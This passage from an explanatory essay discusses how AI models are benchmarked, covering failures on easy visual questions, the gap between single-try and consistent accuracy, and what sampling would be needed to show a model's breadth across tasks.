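The newer models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested also did better with text than with images. In one version of the token-finding test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text added no new information. People did about equally well with either format, but on the pattern puzzles they did much better with pictures (81 percent) than with symbols (about 44 percent). People also had no record of their moves and found it hard to remember them, whereas the models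 were given the full history and had trouble using it.

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built their exam to find failures like these in current models. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers tested 18 models and scored them in several ways.

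| Measure | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96–98% |
| Correct consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

Visual perception questions accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the models. More time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

Part of the fall from 97 to 86 percent is to be expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time will be right four times in a row only 89 percent of the time if its errors are independent. The drop therefore mostly shows how a small error rate adds up when someone needs the right answer every time, rather than a separate weakness. The drop is far larger for weaker models. The difference between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

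The exam also overstates how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Some gaps on easy questions have also closed. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, used to state that ordinary people beat every model tested, but that statement has now been struck out. The human average was 83.7 percent, based on nine people.

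### Leading the ranking and failing the task

A task outside the battery has no weight in a model's general factor score, so failing it does not lower the score. A high score may not even predict a high rank on that task. Haznitrama and colleagues' image puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with general performance in their small sample. At that correlation, a model two standard deviations above average overall should score only 0.18 standard deviations above average on the puzzles.

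The leading model can rank first on a new task and still fail parts of it. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest current models, had the best consistent score on Humanity's First Exam, at 92.4 percent. It fell short on the equivalent of about ten of the exam's 136 question families, all of which contain questions that most people should find easy.

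Overall leaders don't lead in every subject either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164. These differences are small, as expected when the general factor is strong.

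### What would count as evidence of breadth

To measure a model's breadth, a tester would have to define a range of tasks and a standard of success, then count how many tasks in a representative sample the model can do to that standard. Most benchmarks are not representative, because their makers favour questions that separate models, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models get wrong. The sample should include tasks that all models pass or all models fail, although these add nothing to a factor analysis.

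The sample also needs to be large. If a model passes twelve out of twelve tasks drawn at random from some range, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail no more than 22 percent of the tasks in that range. If it passed 100 out of 100, the limit would be 3 percent. Twelve benchmarks chosen for convenience support an even weaker conclusion, however highly their scores correlate.

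An average can hide a serious gap, so the results should include the model's scores in its worst areas as well as its overall pass rate. The model should attempt each task several times, since one success may not be repeated. The tasks should be new to the model if the aim is to distinguish intelligence from achievement. They should also range from trivial to extremely hard, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend, so that failures on easy tasks show up.

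Epoch AI has tried something close to this with its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, graded by the standards applied to people. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round of six models, including these two. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The tasks come from one research organisation, so they cover only a small part of what people do at work. But they test each model against a fixed standard, so a model can't pass just by being better than other models.
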